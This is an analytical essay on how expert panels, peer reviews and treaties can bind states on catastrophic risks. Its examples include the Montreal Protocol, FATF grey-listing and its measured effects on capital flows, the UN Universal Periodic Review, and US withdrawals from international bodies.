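States and government agencies vote in one group, and NGOs and Indigenous peoples' organisations vote in another. International NGOs have two votes each and national NGOs have one. A motion needs a majority in both groups, so neither group can pass one alone, even though the NGOs outnumber the governments. In 2021, members called for a moratorium on deep-sea mining by 81 votes to 18 in the government group and 577 to 32 in the other.

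The vote did not legally bind even the governments that supported it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, continued negotiating rules under which mining could begin. But a resolution can lead to a treaty. In 1963 the members called for a convention on trade in endangered species, and governments agreed on one ten years later.

The union separates findings from policy more clearly than the IPCC does. Thousands of volunteer experts serve on its commissions, and some of them assess species for the Red List, the best-known register of threatened plants and animals. Members elect the heads of the commissions but do not vote on whether a species is endangered. The drawback is that governments can more easily ignore findings they took no part in. Governments can also leave. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave both the union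 and the IPCC.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network is much smaller and more technical. Its members include space agencies, observatories and amateur astronomers. The network grew out of a 2013 UN recommendation, and NASA coordinates its work. Members share observations, and specialist centres calculate the orbits. The network has agreed to issue a warning when an object more than about ten metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. A separate group of space agencies considers how to deflect an asteroid.

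In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January the chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%, and the network issued a warning. The estimate rose to about 3% in mid-February and fell almost to zero within a week. Astronomers expect this pattern because each new observation narrows the range of possible paths. As long as Earth remains inside the range, it takes up a larger share as the range narrows, so the probability tends to rise until an observation puts Earth outside it.

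No government had to approve the warning, and nobody had to debate whether a 1% risk was high enough, because the network had set that threshold in advance. A similar threshold might be useful for other dangers, but asteroids are an easy case politically because no state gains from hiding one and astronomers in many countries can check the calculation. The network also did not have to find out whether governments would pay for a deflection mission or agree on who should carry it out.

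### How expert findings become law under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol turns expert advice into legally binding rules more directly than any of the other three. It began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans and to clean circuit boards. In the upper atmosphere, these chemicals break down and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes how a study by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization helped settle the science. The study involved nearly all the leading figures in the debate, so few were left to contest its finding that even 3% annual growth in CFC production would probably cause dangerous damage to the ozone layer.

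The 1985 Vienna Convention was a framework agreement that set no specific limits. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and requires its parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels that now cover ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The panel members serve as individuals, and governments debate how to respond to the findings but do not edit the reports line by line.

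If the parties want stricter limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, they can "adjust" the schedule. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit becomes legally binding on every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

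The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, an adjustment in 1990 required a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996.

Technical Options Committees do much of the practical work, investigating substitutes in one industry at a time. The solvents committee found that the telephone company AT&T and a small firm had developed a harmless circuit-board cleaner from terpenes, chemicals that the large producers had overlooked. On a site visit, committee experts saw a German soldering machine that reduced the need for cleaning, and several firms agreed to buy it. The committee on halons, which are firefighting gases, worked out how to test equipment without releasing them.

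A government can ask for an exemption if it thinks a use is essential. The committee for that industry examines the request, and if it advises against an exemption, it has to explain its reasons and how the country can manage without one. To limit manufacturers' influence, only users, regulators and standard-setters can be formal members of a committee, although manufacturers help with its investigations.

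The protocol's incentives and oversight also contributed to what the panels achieved. The protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out has an economic cost. Developing countries with low consumption received extra time, and richer countries pay into a fund that covers those countries' agreed costs of switching. To get the money, a country has to set up a national ozone office and prepare a plan for each industry. The parties also report their production and trade every year, and a committee deals with those that fall short of their obligations.

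### Experimentalist governance

de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, use the protocol as their main example of a more general method. The people affected first agree that they share a problem. They set broad, provisional goals, since nobody yet knows the best way to reach them. Local actors then have considerable freedom to try different solutions, but they have to report their results and explain their choices to the others, who compare and question them. Finally, everyone revises the goals and methods in the light of what they have learned. The third and fourth authors of a plan, so to speak, are the engineers and officials who try to carry it out.

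"Peer review" in this theory is looser than a formal examination of one state by others and includes, for example, engineers from competing firms comparing their experience with the same machine. The theory also relies on a "penalty default", an outcome that everyone dislikes and that will follow if they refuse to cooperate. For ozone, the penalty default was largely the threat of trade restrictions, including any that the United States might impose itself.

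The 2014 article does not try to measure how well experimentalist governance works, but the 2013 article discusses failures. At the International Labour Organization, employers' associations and trade unions could veto reforms and did not want other groups speaking for workers. In a poverty programme run by international financial institutions, officials were so sure of the solution that they paid little attention to local advice. The article classifies these schemes as "pseudo-experimentalist" and says that their failure does not count against the theory. That is reasonable if someone can identify such schemes before they fail. Otherwise the theory is hard to test, because any scheme that fails could be reclassified as pseudo-experimentalist.

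Ozone may also have been an unusually favourable case. The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni raised this objection in Boston Review, replying to a later essay in which Sabel and the political scientist David Victor recommended the protocol as a model for climate policy. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the substitutes were more profitable for the largest of them. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion in 1987, whereas oil and gas companies had revenues of about $2.5 trillion in 2019 and no comparable product to switch to. Battistoni argues that better institutions cannot replace a political fight with the fossil fuel industry.

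The objection is convincing about fossil fuels but slightly too simple about ozone. The chemical company DuPont stopped developing promising substitutes in 1981 because it could not then sell them profitably. Regulation helped create the market that made them profitable. The committees also made some of their best progress on solvents and halons, where observers had least expected it.

The method looks less promising for catastrophic risks. According to the paper, it is likely to struggle where states disagree on basic principles, where no penalty default is available and where mistakes are serious and irreversible. A factory that chooses a poor solvent can replace it the following year, but a laboratory cannot recall an engineered virus that has started a pandemic. No substitute would let a nuclear power profit from giving up its arsenal. The method seems better suited to precautions against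 such dangers, such as ventilation standards or laboratory training, where countries can try different approaches and survive the ones that fail.

### A panel for every catastrophic risk

One proposal would extend the IPCC's approach to all risks that could cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation. A UN General Assembly resolution would create an Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks, in which each participating country would have one delegate. Volunteer experts would write reports on particular risks, such as nuclear weapons or super-volcanoes, and on questions that many of them share, such as how to forecast rare events. The proposal's supporters want governments to be able to compare the risks and see how one might set off another.

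The design is meant to avoid some of the IPCC's problems. Authors would report disagreements and unlikely but severe outcomes without having to seek consensus. They would also recommend policies, which the IPCC does not do. Delegates could vote remotely, and each line of a summary would need the support of 90% of them. No single government could block a line, but if all 193 UN members voted, 20 of them could. A nuclear power that lost such a vote would also have less reason to feel politically bound by the result.

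A critic of the proposal objected that the IPCC became influential when governments were keen to cooperate, and that even then it did little to change climate policy. The critic warned that, with rivalry between the great powers growing and many voters hostile to international bodies, a similar panel might make catastrophic risks as divisive as climate change. The proposal's author replied that the IPCC had not caused the division over climate policy and had made the basic science harder to dispute, and that a similar panel on biodiversity, set up in 2012, had not polarised opinion. The critic answered that biodiversity matters too little in American politics to be divisive.

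The IPCC's record supports part of each argument. Emissions kept rising for decades after its first report, so agreement on the science was not enough, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without the IPCC. The value of a new panel depends on what is keeping governments from acting. A trusted assessment could be an advance for super-volcanoes, where no organisation has a mandate and estimates of the danger differ enormously. It would probably add less on nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers already know what their weapons can do.

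A single panel might also be the wrong design. Before the UN created a scientific panel on AI, Pouget and colleagues doubted that one process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They recommended a slow assessment with governments closely involved and a separate annual report by independent scientists. The same division could work for other fast-moving dangers, although poorer countries that already struggle to review the IPCC's drafts would have two sets of reports to follow.

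## What it means to bind a state

A rule or recommendation can bind a state legally, politically or economically. It binds legally if the state has consented to it as law. It binds politically if leaders who ignore it lose votes, allies or influence, and economically if ignoring it makes it harder for the state to trade, borrow or get aid. When diplomats call a text "non-binding", they usually mean only that it creates no legal duty.

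A legal duty can exist without consequences for breaching it. The recognised nuclear powers have a treaty obligation to disarm that nobody has enforced. The UN Convention against Corruption legally binds almost every country, but its review has lacked systematic follow-up, so a government could leave a gap in its laws for years and hear little more about it.

A recommendation can also be expensive to ignore although no law requires a state to follow it. The table compares five arrangements.

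| Arrangement | Legal duty | Main source of political cost | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | To meet the limits on each chemical | Yearly reports to the other parties | Trade restrictions on outsiders |
| OECD bribery review | To criminalise foreign bribery, but not to follow reviewers' advice | Repeated questioning; published reports | Rare, such as a threat to blacklist a country's companies |
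| UN anti-corruption review | To keep the convention, but not to follow reviewers' advice | Published summaries | None built in |
| UN Universal Periodic Review | Only under human rights law that already applies to the state | A public session with other governments | None built in |
| Financial Action Task Force | None from its recommendations | Published ratings and lists | Possible loss of foreign finance |

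### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) probably comes closest to binding states without a treaty. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. By 2022 its members were 37 countries and territories and two regional organisations. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, which brings the total to more than 200 countries and territories, so a government cannot avoid an evaluation simply by staying out of the FATF.

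The standards consist of 40 recommendations to governments. These include making money laundering and the financing of terrorism crimes, and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The standards also cover the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The recommendations are not treaty law, but governments that adopt them write them into national law, which then binds the banks.

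*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how an FATF evaluation proceeds. The secretariat agrees on a timetable with the country at least six months before the visit. It then picks a team of assessors, usually five, from experts whom member governments have offered. The team must include at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. Assessors can ask for any document they think necessary, and they normally spend about ten working days in the country.

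At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, the meeting of all members that decides on the report. In that time the assessors draft the report, outside reviewers comment on it, and the country argues about its ratings. Campaign groups and charities can send the assessors evidence before the visit, but the UNCAC Coalition says they are not told whether it was used and cannot attend the plenary.

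The report grades the country on technical compliance and effectiveness. The technical compliance ratings cover how well the country's laws and institutions meet each recommendation, on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". The effectiveness ratings cover whether the system produces results, such as confiscating criminals' money. A country with compliant laws can still be rated poorly on effectiveness.

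The plenary decides the final text. At the OECD's bribery group, members need consensus minus one to adopt a report, whereas at the FATF, according to Carraro and Jongen, members need it to overrule the assessors. This favours the assessors, because a country that wants a better rating has to persuade everyone else. The wider network then checks the report's quality and consistency before the FATF publishes it. Under the procedures that applied in 2022, a country in good standing had to report on its progress after three years, and every country faced a fuller follow-up after five.

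### How a public list raises the cost of finance

Three times a year, the FATF updates two public lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The "blacklist" is for those that have made too little progress or will not cooperate. A poor report does not automatically lead to a listing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, describes a case-by-case process with debate and repeated extensions.

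In October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the blacklist, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to require extra checks on business with Myanmar. A US Treasury bureau told American banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their own procedures.

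Grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. Its effect depends on private banks, which risk penalties at home if they handle criminal money. Many banks and payment companies use automated systems to assign each country a risk level, which they typically update when the FATF publishes its lists. A payment from a newly listed country may then need more paperwork. A foreign bank may also lower its lending limits or close the accounts through which local banks make international payments, because it may not earn enough from a small country to justify the extra checks.

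Under this division of labour, each bank acts to protect itself, so no government has to vote for a penalty or give up trade for the common good, a requirement that weakens many sanctions. But it also puts part of the cost on importers, borrowers and families who receive money from abroad, who are not responsible for the country's banking laws.

### How much does listing cost?

The effect of a listing is hard to separate from its causes. The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which deter investors anyway, and some banks react before the evaluation is finished.

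*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) gives an influential early estimate, based on data on 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, that listing reduced bank inflows by around 15–16%. Listing also significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism, which suggests that governments responded to the pressure.

Kida and Paetzold looked at a broader range of investment in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. To account for other influences on investment, including American interest rates and a country's growth and credit rating, they used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks out the most relevant of many possible control variables. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF grey-listed a country. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other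 flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3%. They also examined the quarters around each listing separately and found a sharp drop followed by a recovery.

Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect in data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP in the period around a listing, after controlling for many other influences. To separate the effect of the list from what investors already knew, they also compared flows immediately before and after publication, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after coming off the list, probably because banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

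Other researchers doubt that there is any general effect. A re-analysis of Morse's work found that missing data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in the main model. When it included all 47 and 88 countries that the FATF had never listed, the estimated fall in bank flows shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. It also found no significant fall in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One possible explanation is that banks already consult many competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, so a warning about a whole country adds little to what they know.

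Lagarda and Verastegui attribute many of the earlier weak results to annual data and poorly chosen controls. Those problems cannot fully explain the re-analysis's result, because it used quarterly figures and, in one version, the same controls as Morse. But the version that covered all the listed countries had no economic controls, and an average across so many countries could hide serious losses in a few. Listing probably reduces inflows to some open, poorer economies, but the size of the loss is uncertain and the largest estimates look too high.

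Governments may respond even if the loss from a listing is small. Officials in many countries believe that a listing would hurt their economy, and they change laws to avoid one. A review can therefore bind a state through expected as well as actual losses, though this expectation could fade if several governments ignored a listing and nothing happened to them.

### Laws without results

The FATF has been better at changing laws than at showing that the laws work. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the recommendation to criminalize money laundering. But field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst performers. Data leaks showed similar failures, such as Swiss bankers at HSBC helping clients hide about €180 billion from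 tax authorities.

Part of the problem was what *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found: the FATF's third round of evaluations dealt almost entirely with whether countries had adopted the standards and appeared to run the right programmes. The FATF had not shown that following its standards made money laundering less likely, and relied on the idea being plausible. The separate effectiveness rating was meant to correct this. The fifth round, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, gives that rating more weight.

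There are still no good measures of whether the rules reduce money laundering. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept or seize between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. These figures leave out any crime that the rules deter or make more expensive, so they do not prove that the system fails. The studies of capital flows do not settle the question either. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern pressure on governments and banks, not whether money laundering has fallen.

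A similar review of laboratory safety or pandemic plans could have the same problem. Assessors can quickly confirm that a country has a law or an emergency committee, but it is much harder to judge whether either would work in a crisis. If a bad rating harms a country, its government also has more reason to produce whatever the assessors count.

### Powerful states and the lists

Most of the places on the FATF's lists are poorer countries. *Greylisted and Red Flags*, a 2025 commentary by the consultancy Insight Threat Intelligence, found that only three of the places then listed were in the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco have since come off the grey list. Weak institutions explain some of this pattern, since poorer countries have less money for financial supervision. But the poor performance of banks in wealthy countries suggests that weak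 institutions are not the whole explanation.

Russia is the clearest test of how the FATF treats a powerful member. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the FATF declared that the war contradicted its principles. That June it barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews and membership, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*. In February 2023 it suspended Russia, the first time it had suspended a member. Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war* reports that Russia could no longer attend meetings or see documents but still had to apply the standards.

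Ukraine wanted the FATF to blacklist Russia and so call on banks everywhere to treat it as a high-risk country, but the FATF has not done this. At the October 2024 plenary, members discussed a Ukrainian proposal but left Russia off the list, while adding Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon to the grey list (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*). In February 2026 the FATF confirmed that Russia was still suspended (FATF, 2026).

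The decision may be defensible, because the lists are supposed to identify weak controls on illicit money, and a country that invades its neighbour may still supervise its banks competently. Listing Russia because of the war would make the lists look like ordinary sanctions, and banks might then trust them less as a guide to financial risk. Politics is probably also an obstacle, since the FATF works by consensus and its members include China and India, which have continued to trade heavily with Russia.

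Suspension has not cut Russia off from the wider network either. In May 2026 a Russian official, Yury Chikhanchin, chaired the plenary of the Eurasian Group, the FATF's regional body for Russia and several of its neighbours. EAG (2026), the group's own account, records that FATF staff and delegations from the United States and Iran attended. Russia therefore remains inside the system of evaluation and helps to lead reviews of other countries' finances, even though it has lost its say in the main body.

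The FATF's strength therefore depends heavily on which state is under review. A listing would hurt a small country that relies on foreign banks far more than it would hurt the United States, whose currency and banks give the lists much of their force. Most catastrophic risks involve at least one state in a similarly strong position.

### A review of everyone, with no penalty

The UN Universal Periodic Review of human rights has the opposite strengths. It examines each of the 193 UN members about once every five years. The reviewers work from the government's own report, a compilation of findings by UN bodies, and a summary of submissions from outside groups. Any UN member can then question the government and make recommendations at a public session lasting three and a half hours.

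The government under review says which recommendations it supports and "notes" the rest. Diplomats usually speak for the other states, in coordination with their ministries, so the discussion tends to be less technical than in an anti-corruption review. Outsiders have a larger role than in the FATF because they can attend the session as well as submit evidence. Some also help put recommendations into practice afterwards. Carraro and Jongen describe how UPR Info, a Geneva-based organisation, does this with local partners in selected countries.

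The review produces no ratings or lists that banks could use, and it carries no other economic penalty. A government that ignores its recommendations may face criticism at home and awkward questions at its next review. That can matter where courts, newspapers and opposition parties are free to take up the findings, but elsewhere the government has little reason to worry.

Until recently, governments took part in the Universal Periodic Review, even if belatedly. Israel missed its session in January 2013 but took part that October. The United States took part in 2010, 2015 and 2020, then refused to attend the session on its own record in November 2025. The UN Human Rights Council can address persistent non-cooperation "as appropriate", but its rules do not specify a penalty. The Council relies mainly on embarrassment, which does not work on a government willing to announce its absence in advance.

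The FATF can evaluate or list a country even if its government objects, and the FATF's blacklist has long included Iran and North Korea, which are not members. Banks can become more cautious about a country without its government's cooperation. A human rights review depends much more on conversation with the government, so it suffers more when the government does not attend.

### Leaving

A review process most clearly fails to bind a state when the state leaves it. A state that rejects a report still has to listen to it and usually has to reply, but a state that leaves does neither.

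In January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the UN's framework convention on climate change, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its counterpart on biodiversity, the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law. Separately, the United States has left the World Health Organization.

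The legal effect differs from body to body. For UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. The climate panel has no treaty of its own, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, so the government could leave by no longer sending delegates or money, and a later president could return just as easily. The framework convention is a treaty, and withdrawal takes effect only a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the order could not by itself end American obligations under it.

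The climate panel still meets, and American scientists can still take part because governments are not the only ones who nominate authors. American NGOs keep their own votes in the conservation union. Hybrid bodies have this advantage over reviews in which only states participate. But scientists and NGOs cannot replace the US government's funding, and their agreement to a report does not commit the White House to anything.

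In September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption peer review, in which it had participated since 2000. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026). The Council of Europe thanked the United States for its contributions and said it was welcome to resume cooperation.

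Jongen's survey recorded the high opinion of officials who took part in the review, not of the political leaders who decided to leave it. In explaining that decision, the State Department complained about annual fees and said that membership had brought no real benefit to national security, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *特朗普政府再“退群”* (2026). The department preferred to fight corruption abroad with visa restrictions, sanctions and targeted aid. After leaving a review of its own conduct, the United States could still put economic pressure on others.

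When a government leaves a review, it shows that those in power expected to lose less by leaving than by staying. The review may still have had some influence, since a government may leave precisely because the criticism annoys it. Governments can leave treaties too, but a notice period gives opponents at home and allies abroad some time to object.

### How states escape

States can avoid being bound at several points, and some designs make it harder.

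- A state can decline to join. Several large exporting economies remain outside the OECD's bribery review, whereas the FATF's regional bodies leave few places to hide.
- It can take part only formally, by filling in the questionnaires and passing model laws that nobody applies. Reviewers can catch this only if they test results as well as reading legislation.
- It can control access to people, places and documents. In 2026 the United States departed from its usual practice and declined to invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to its midterm elections.
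- It can block or weaken the text if the rules require its agreement, or ask friendly governments to do so if they do not.
- It can ignore the findings, which is easiest when no one follows up and the public never hears of them.
- It can leave. The remaining members may go on criticising it, but they will have more influence if banks, trading partners or its own citizens still care what they say.

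## The argument that review and expert bodies can complement treaties

States can refuse, weaken or leave a review, so a review is a poor replacement for a strong treaty. The case for using reviews and expert bodies alongside treaties is more modest. It has five premises:

1. Strong treaties on catastrophic risks are scarce or slow.
2. Reviews and assessments need less consent from states than treaties do.
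3. Outside experts add knowledge or independence that officials lack.
4. The findings change what states do.
5. Reviews and expert bodies do not displace stronger rules.

If the findings change nothing, a review is only an expense. If reviews displace stronger rules, they could leave everyone less safe than before.

### Are strong treaties scarce or slow?

The shortage extends beyond catastrophic risks. De Búrca and colleagues argue that comprehensive international agreements became much harder to conclude after the mid-1990s. The United States and the European Community took eight years to agree on the terms of the World Trade Organization (WTO). They then abolished the old trade agreement, which left other countries little choice but to accept the new one. Since then, China, India and Brazil have grown much richer, and two powers can no longer impose a treaty like this. Negotiators now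 have to satisfy more governments with more varied aims.

But the obstacles that keep treaties scarce may also weaken reviews. A government that rejects a treaty on engineered viruses because it wants to avoid constraints has the same reason to reject a thorough review of its laboratories.

One reply is that governments often do not know what they want until they have studied a problem. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaty-making as a process in which states explore and sometimes discover their interests. At least thirteen American departments, agencies and White House offices helped prepare for the 1985 ozone convention. An expert assessment can persuade some offices even if others remain opposed. This reply works best for dangers that governments still understand poorly, unlike nuclear weapons.

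### Do reviews need less consent?

A government can usually join a review without a vote in parliament, and scientists can often assess a danger without asking any government. However, states may consent easily because they give up so little. A government with something to hide can safely volunteer if it controls what reviewers see. It can also stay away, leaving the reviewers to spend their time on states that were already fairly careful.

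Some arrangements don't need a state's consent to each decision. The Financial Action Task Force can list a country over its government's objections. States can also consent once, by joining a treaty, to a process for making many later decisions. As Chayes and Chayes explain, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization can make rules on flight operations and safety by vote, without a new treaty each time. Many treaties with such powers let a dissatisfied state opt out of a particular rule. The premise is therefore true, but a review that requires very little consent from states will usually have little power over them.

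### What do outside experts add?

Outsiders are most useful when they have local knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s, tuna boats in the eastern Pacific killed many dolphins by setting nets around them. De Búrca and colleagues describe how campaign groups drew attention to the problem, while fishers and observers on the boats identified the most dangerous practices and helped find ways to avoid them. When the governments reached a deadlock, NGOs organised the agreement that kept the arrangement going. By contrast, the experts who reviewed labour standards for the International Labour Organization lacked this knowledge, and governments typically ignored their reports.

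Experts independent of governments may still have their own interests. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Scientists at CERN, the laboratory that runs it, assessed whether it could cause a disaster and found no significant risk. Some other experts disagreed, and people who sued to stop the collider could not get a court to examine the question properly. The collider has caused no catastrophe, but Wilson objects that the scientists who judged the risk also wanted the experiment to go ahead.

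A mixed membership can reduce this problem because members with different interests can question one another's claims. The ozone committees, for example, drew heavily on companies' knowledge but also on that of others. This balance is harder to achieve in a small field such as research on dangerous viruses, where many of the best-informed people depend on the work for their careers. A panel that excluded them all would be more independent but might miss the most important risks.

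### Do findings change what states do?

The best-known dispute on this question is about why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom do so deliberately and that three other causes are more common.

A treaty's wording may be ambiguous. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this lack of reaction encouraged the Soviet Union to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border, a location much harder to justify under the treaty.

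A government may also lack the means to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. Finally, social and economic changes take time, so a government may seem to be cheating when it is only partway through a reform.

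If Chayes and Chayes are right, reviews should work well. Reviewers can clarify what a rule means, find out what help a country needs and check its progress. Sanctions would matter less, and Chayes and Chayes consider them costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, answer that high compliance may only mean that treaties demand little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals are worth paying for. She compares concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and finds few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose easy treaties, so a researcher who counts violations also needs to consider what Downs and colleagues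 call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

A model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty shows why depth matters. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its promise. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent return cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

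Several agreements fit this pattern. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50–70%. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution, was widely admired as a success for expert networks. According to Downs and colleagues, its members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased.

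Neither side has settled the matter. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure compliance, and that they assume states generally try to comply because this is a useful starting point for improving treaties. The orchestra story is therefore a better answer to people who cite high compliance rates than to their article. Downs and colleagues admit that some arms agreements from around 1990 required deep cuts without providing for enforcement, and suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains them. They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow because companies had already made most of the cuts in CFCs before states ratified it. "Shallow" seems a fairer description of the protocol's first targets than of the complete phase-out that followed.

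Both groups could learn from the history of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but Downs and colleagues report that discharges were many times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would no longer fill dirty oil tanks with seawater and then empty them. Compliance was almost perfect. The new rule was much easier to check, because an inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks. Transparency also worked because a penalty came with it: a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. It might similarly be easier to verify that a machine for making DNA has screening software than to find out what its owner plans to make.

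The effect of a review on catastrophic risk therefore depends on why a state is dangerous. A health ministry without trained laboratory inspectors may welcome advice and money. A government that is hiding a weapons programme already understands the rule and is able to obey it, so reviewers can do little unless they can discover the programme and someone is willing to act.

Evidence on voluntary arrangements is mixed too. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that, four years later, most people interviewed about four high-income countries said the code had caused no significant change in policy or regulation. This was also the finding after eleven months. Under the Paris Agreement, governments set their own climate targets and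 review progress together. *Beyond Pledge and Review* describes doubts that peer pressure will make the targets ambitious enough, but also research suggesting that preparing them stimulates national climate policy.

*Intergovernmental Interaction in Compliance with an International Environmental Agreement* (2015), a statistical study of an agreement on responsible fishing, found that countries made more effort to comply when other participants did. This supports the idea that a review can help simply by showing who is complying. But the data were cross-sectional, so they do not show whether a country complies more after its neighbours do.

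The subject of a review may matter less than one might expect. FASoS Research's *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'* reports a comparison of five peer reviews in which neither the policy field nor the host organisation could explain differences in peer and public pressure. This gives some hope for reviews in new fields, though five cases cannot show how governments would behave when their own weapons are at stake.

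### Do reviews displace stronger rules?

A government that dislikes inspections can offer a review instead and then point to it as proof of good faith. Some states have complained of this kind of false assurance in discussions about biological weapons. Diplomats also have limited time, and questionnaires leave them less of it for negotiating a treaty. Downs and colleagues similarly worry that relying on dialogue instead of enforcement would limit states to shallow agreements.

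Supporters can point to weak arrangements that grew stronger. Chayes and Chayes note that the states that joined a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979 at first agreed only to cooperate, then added limits on sulphur emissions in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. De Búrca and colleagues observe that flexible forms of governance often build on formal treaties and can complement them.

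But the Mediterranean Plan began with a weak consensus and stayed weak. None of these works directly tests whether a review displaces a treaty, which would be hard because nobody can observe the treaty that governments might have made if they had not settled for a review. This premise has the least evidence. As a precaution, when the review begins, governments could set a date for reopening treaty talks. A government that sincerely regards the review as a first step should have little reason to object.

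### Five ways to complement a treaty

Review and expert bodies can prepare a treaty, fill in its standards, monitor it, update it or stand in while none exists. They are better suited to some of these jobs than others.

Experts help prepare a treaty by establishing enough of the facts for governments to accept limits. The 1985 ozone convention, for example, committed its parties to cooperate on research before they agreed on any limits.

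Experts can also supply the details that a treaty leaves open. De Búrca and colleagues give the example of a Mexican complaint about American tuna labels. In its 2012 ruling, the WTO's appeal body confirmed that countries may restrict trade on environmental grounds if the restrictions follow standards from a competent international body that is open to everyone with an interest. A standard that was not a treaty could therefore help decide a treaty dispute. Expert standards for laboratories might gain legal force in a similar way.

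How much peer review can contribute to monitoring depends on who suffers from a breach. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares several fields. In trade, the country that loses business has a reason to complain. In human rights, other states lose little directly from a breach, so treaties rely on reports and individual complaints. In disarmament, a single state's breach threatens everyone, so independent inspection is very important, and peer review can supplement it but not replace it.

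Self-reporting is especially unreliable when a government wants to look prepared. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a comment on the 2025 pandemic agreement, calls for combining self-reporting with independent review. It points out that most existing tools for monitoring pandemic preparedness are voluntary or rely on self-reporting.

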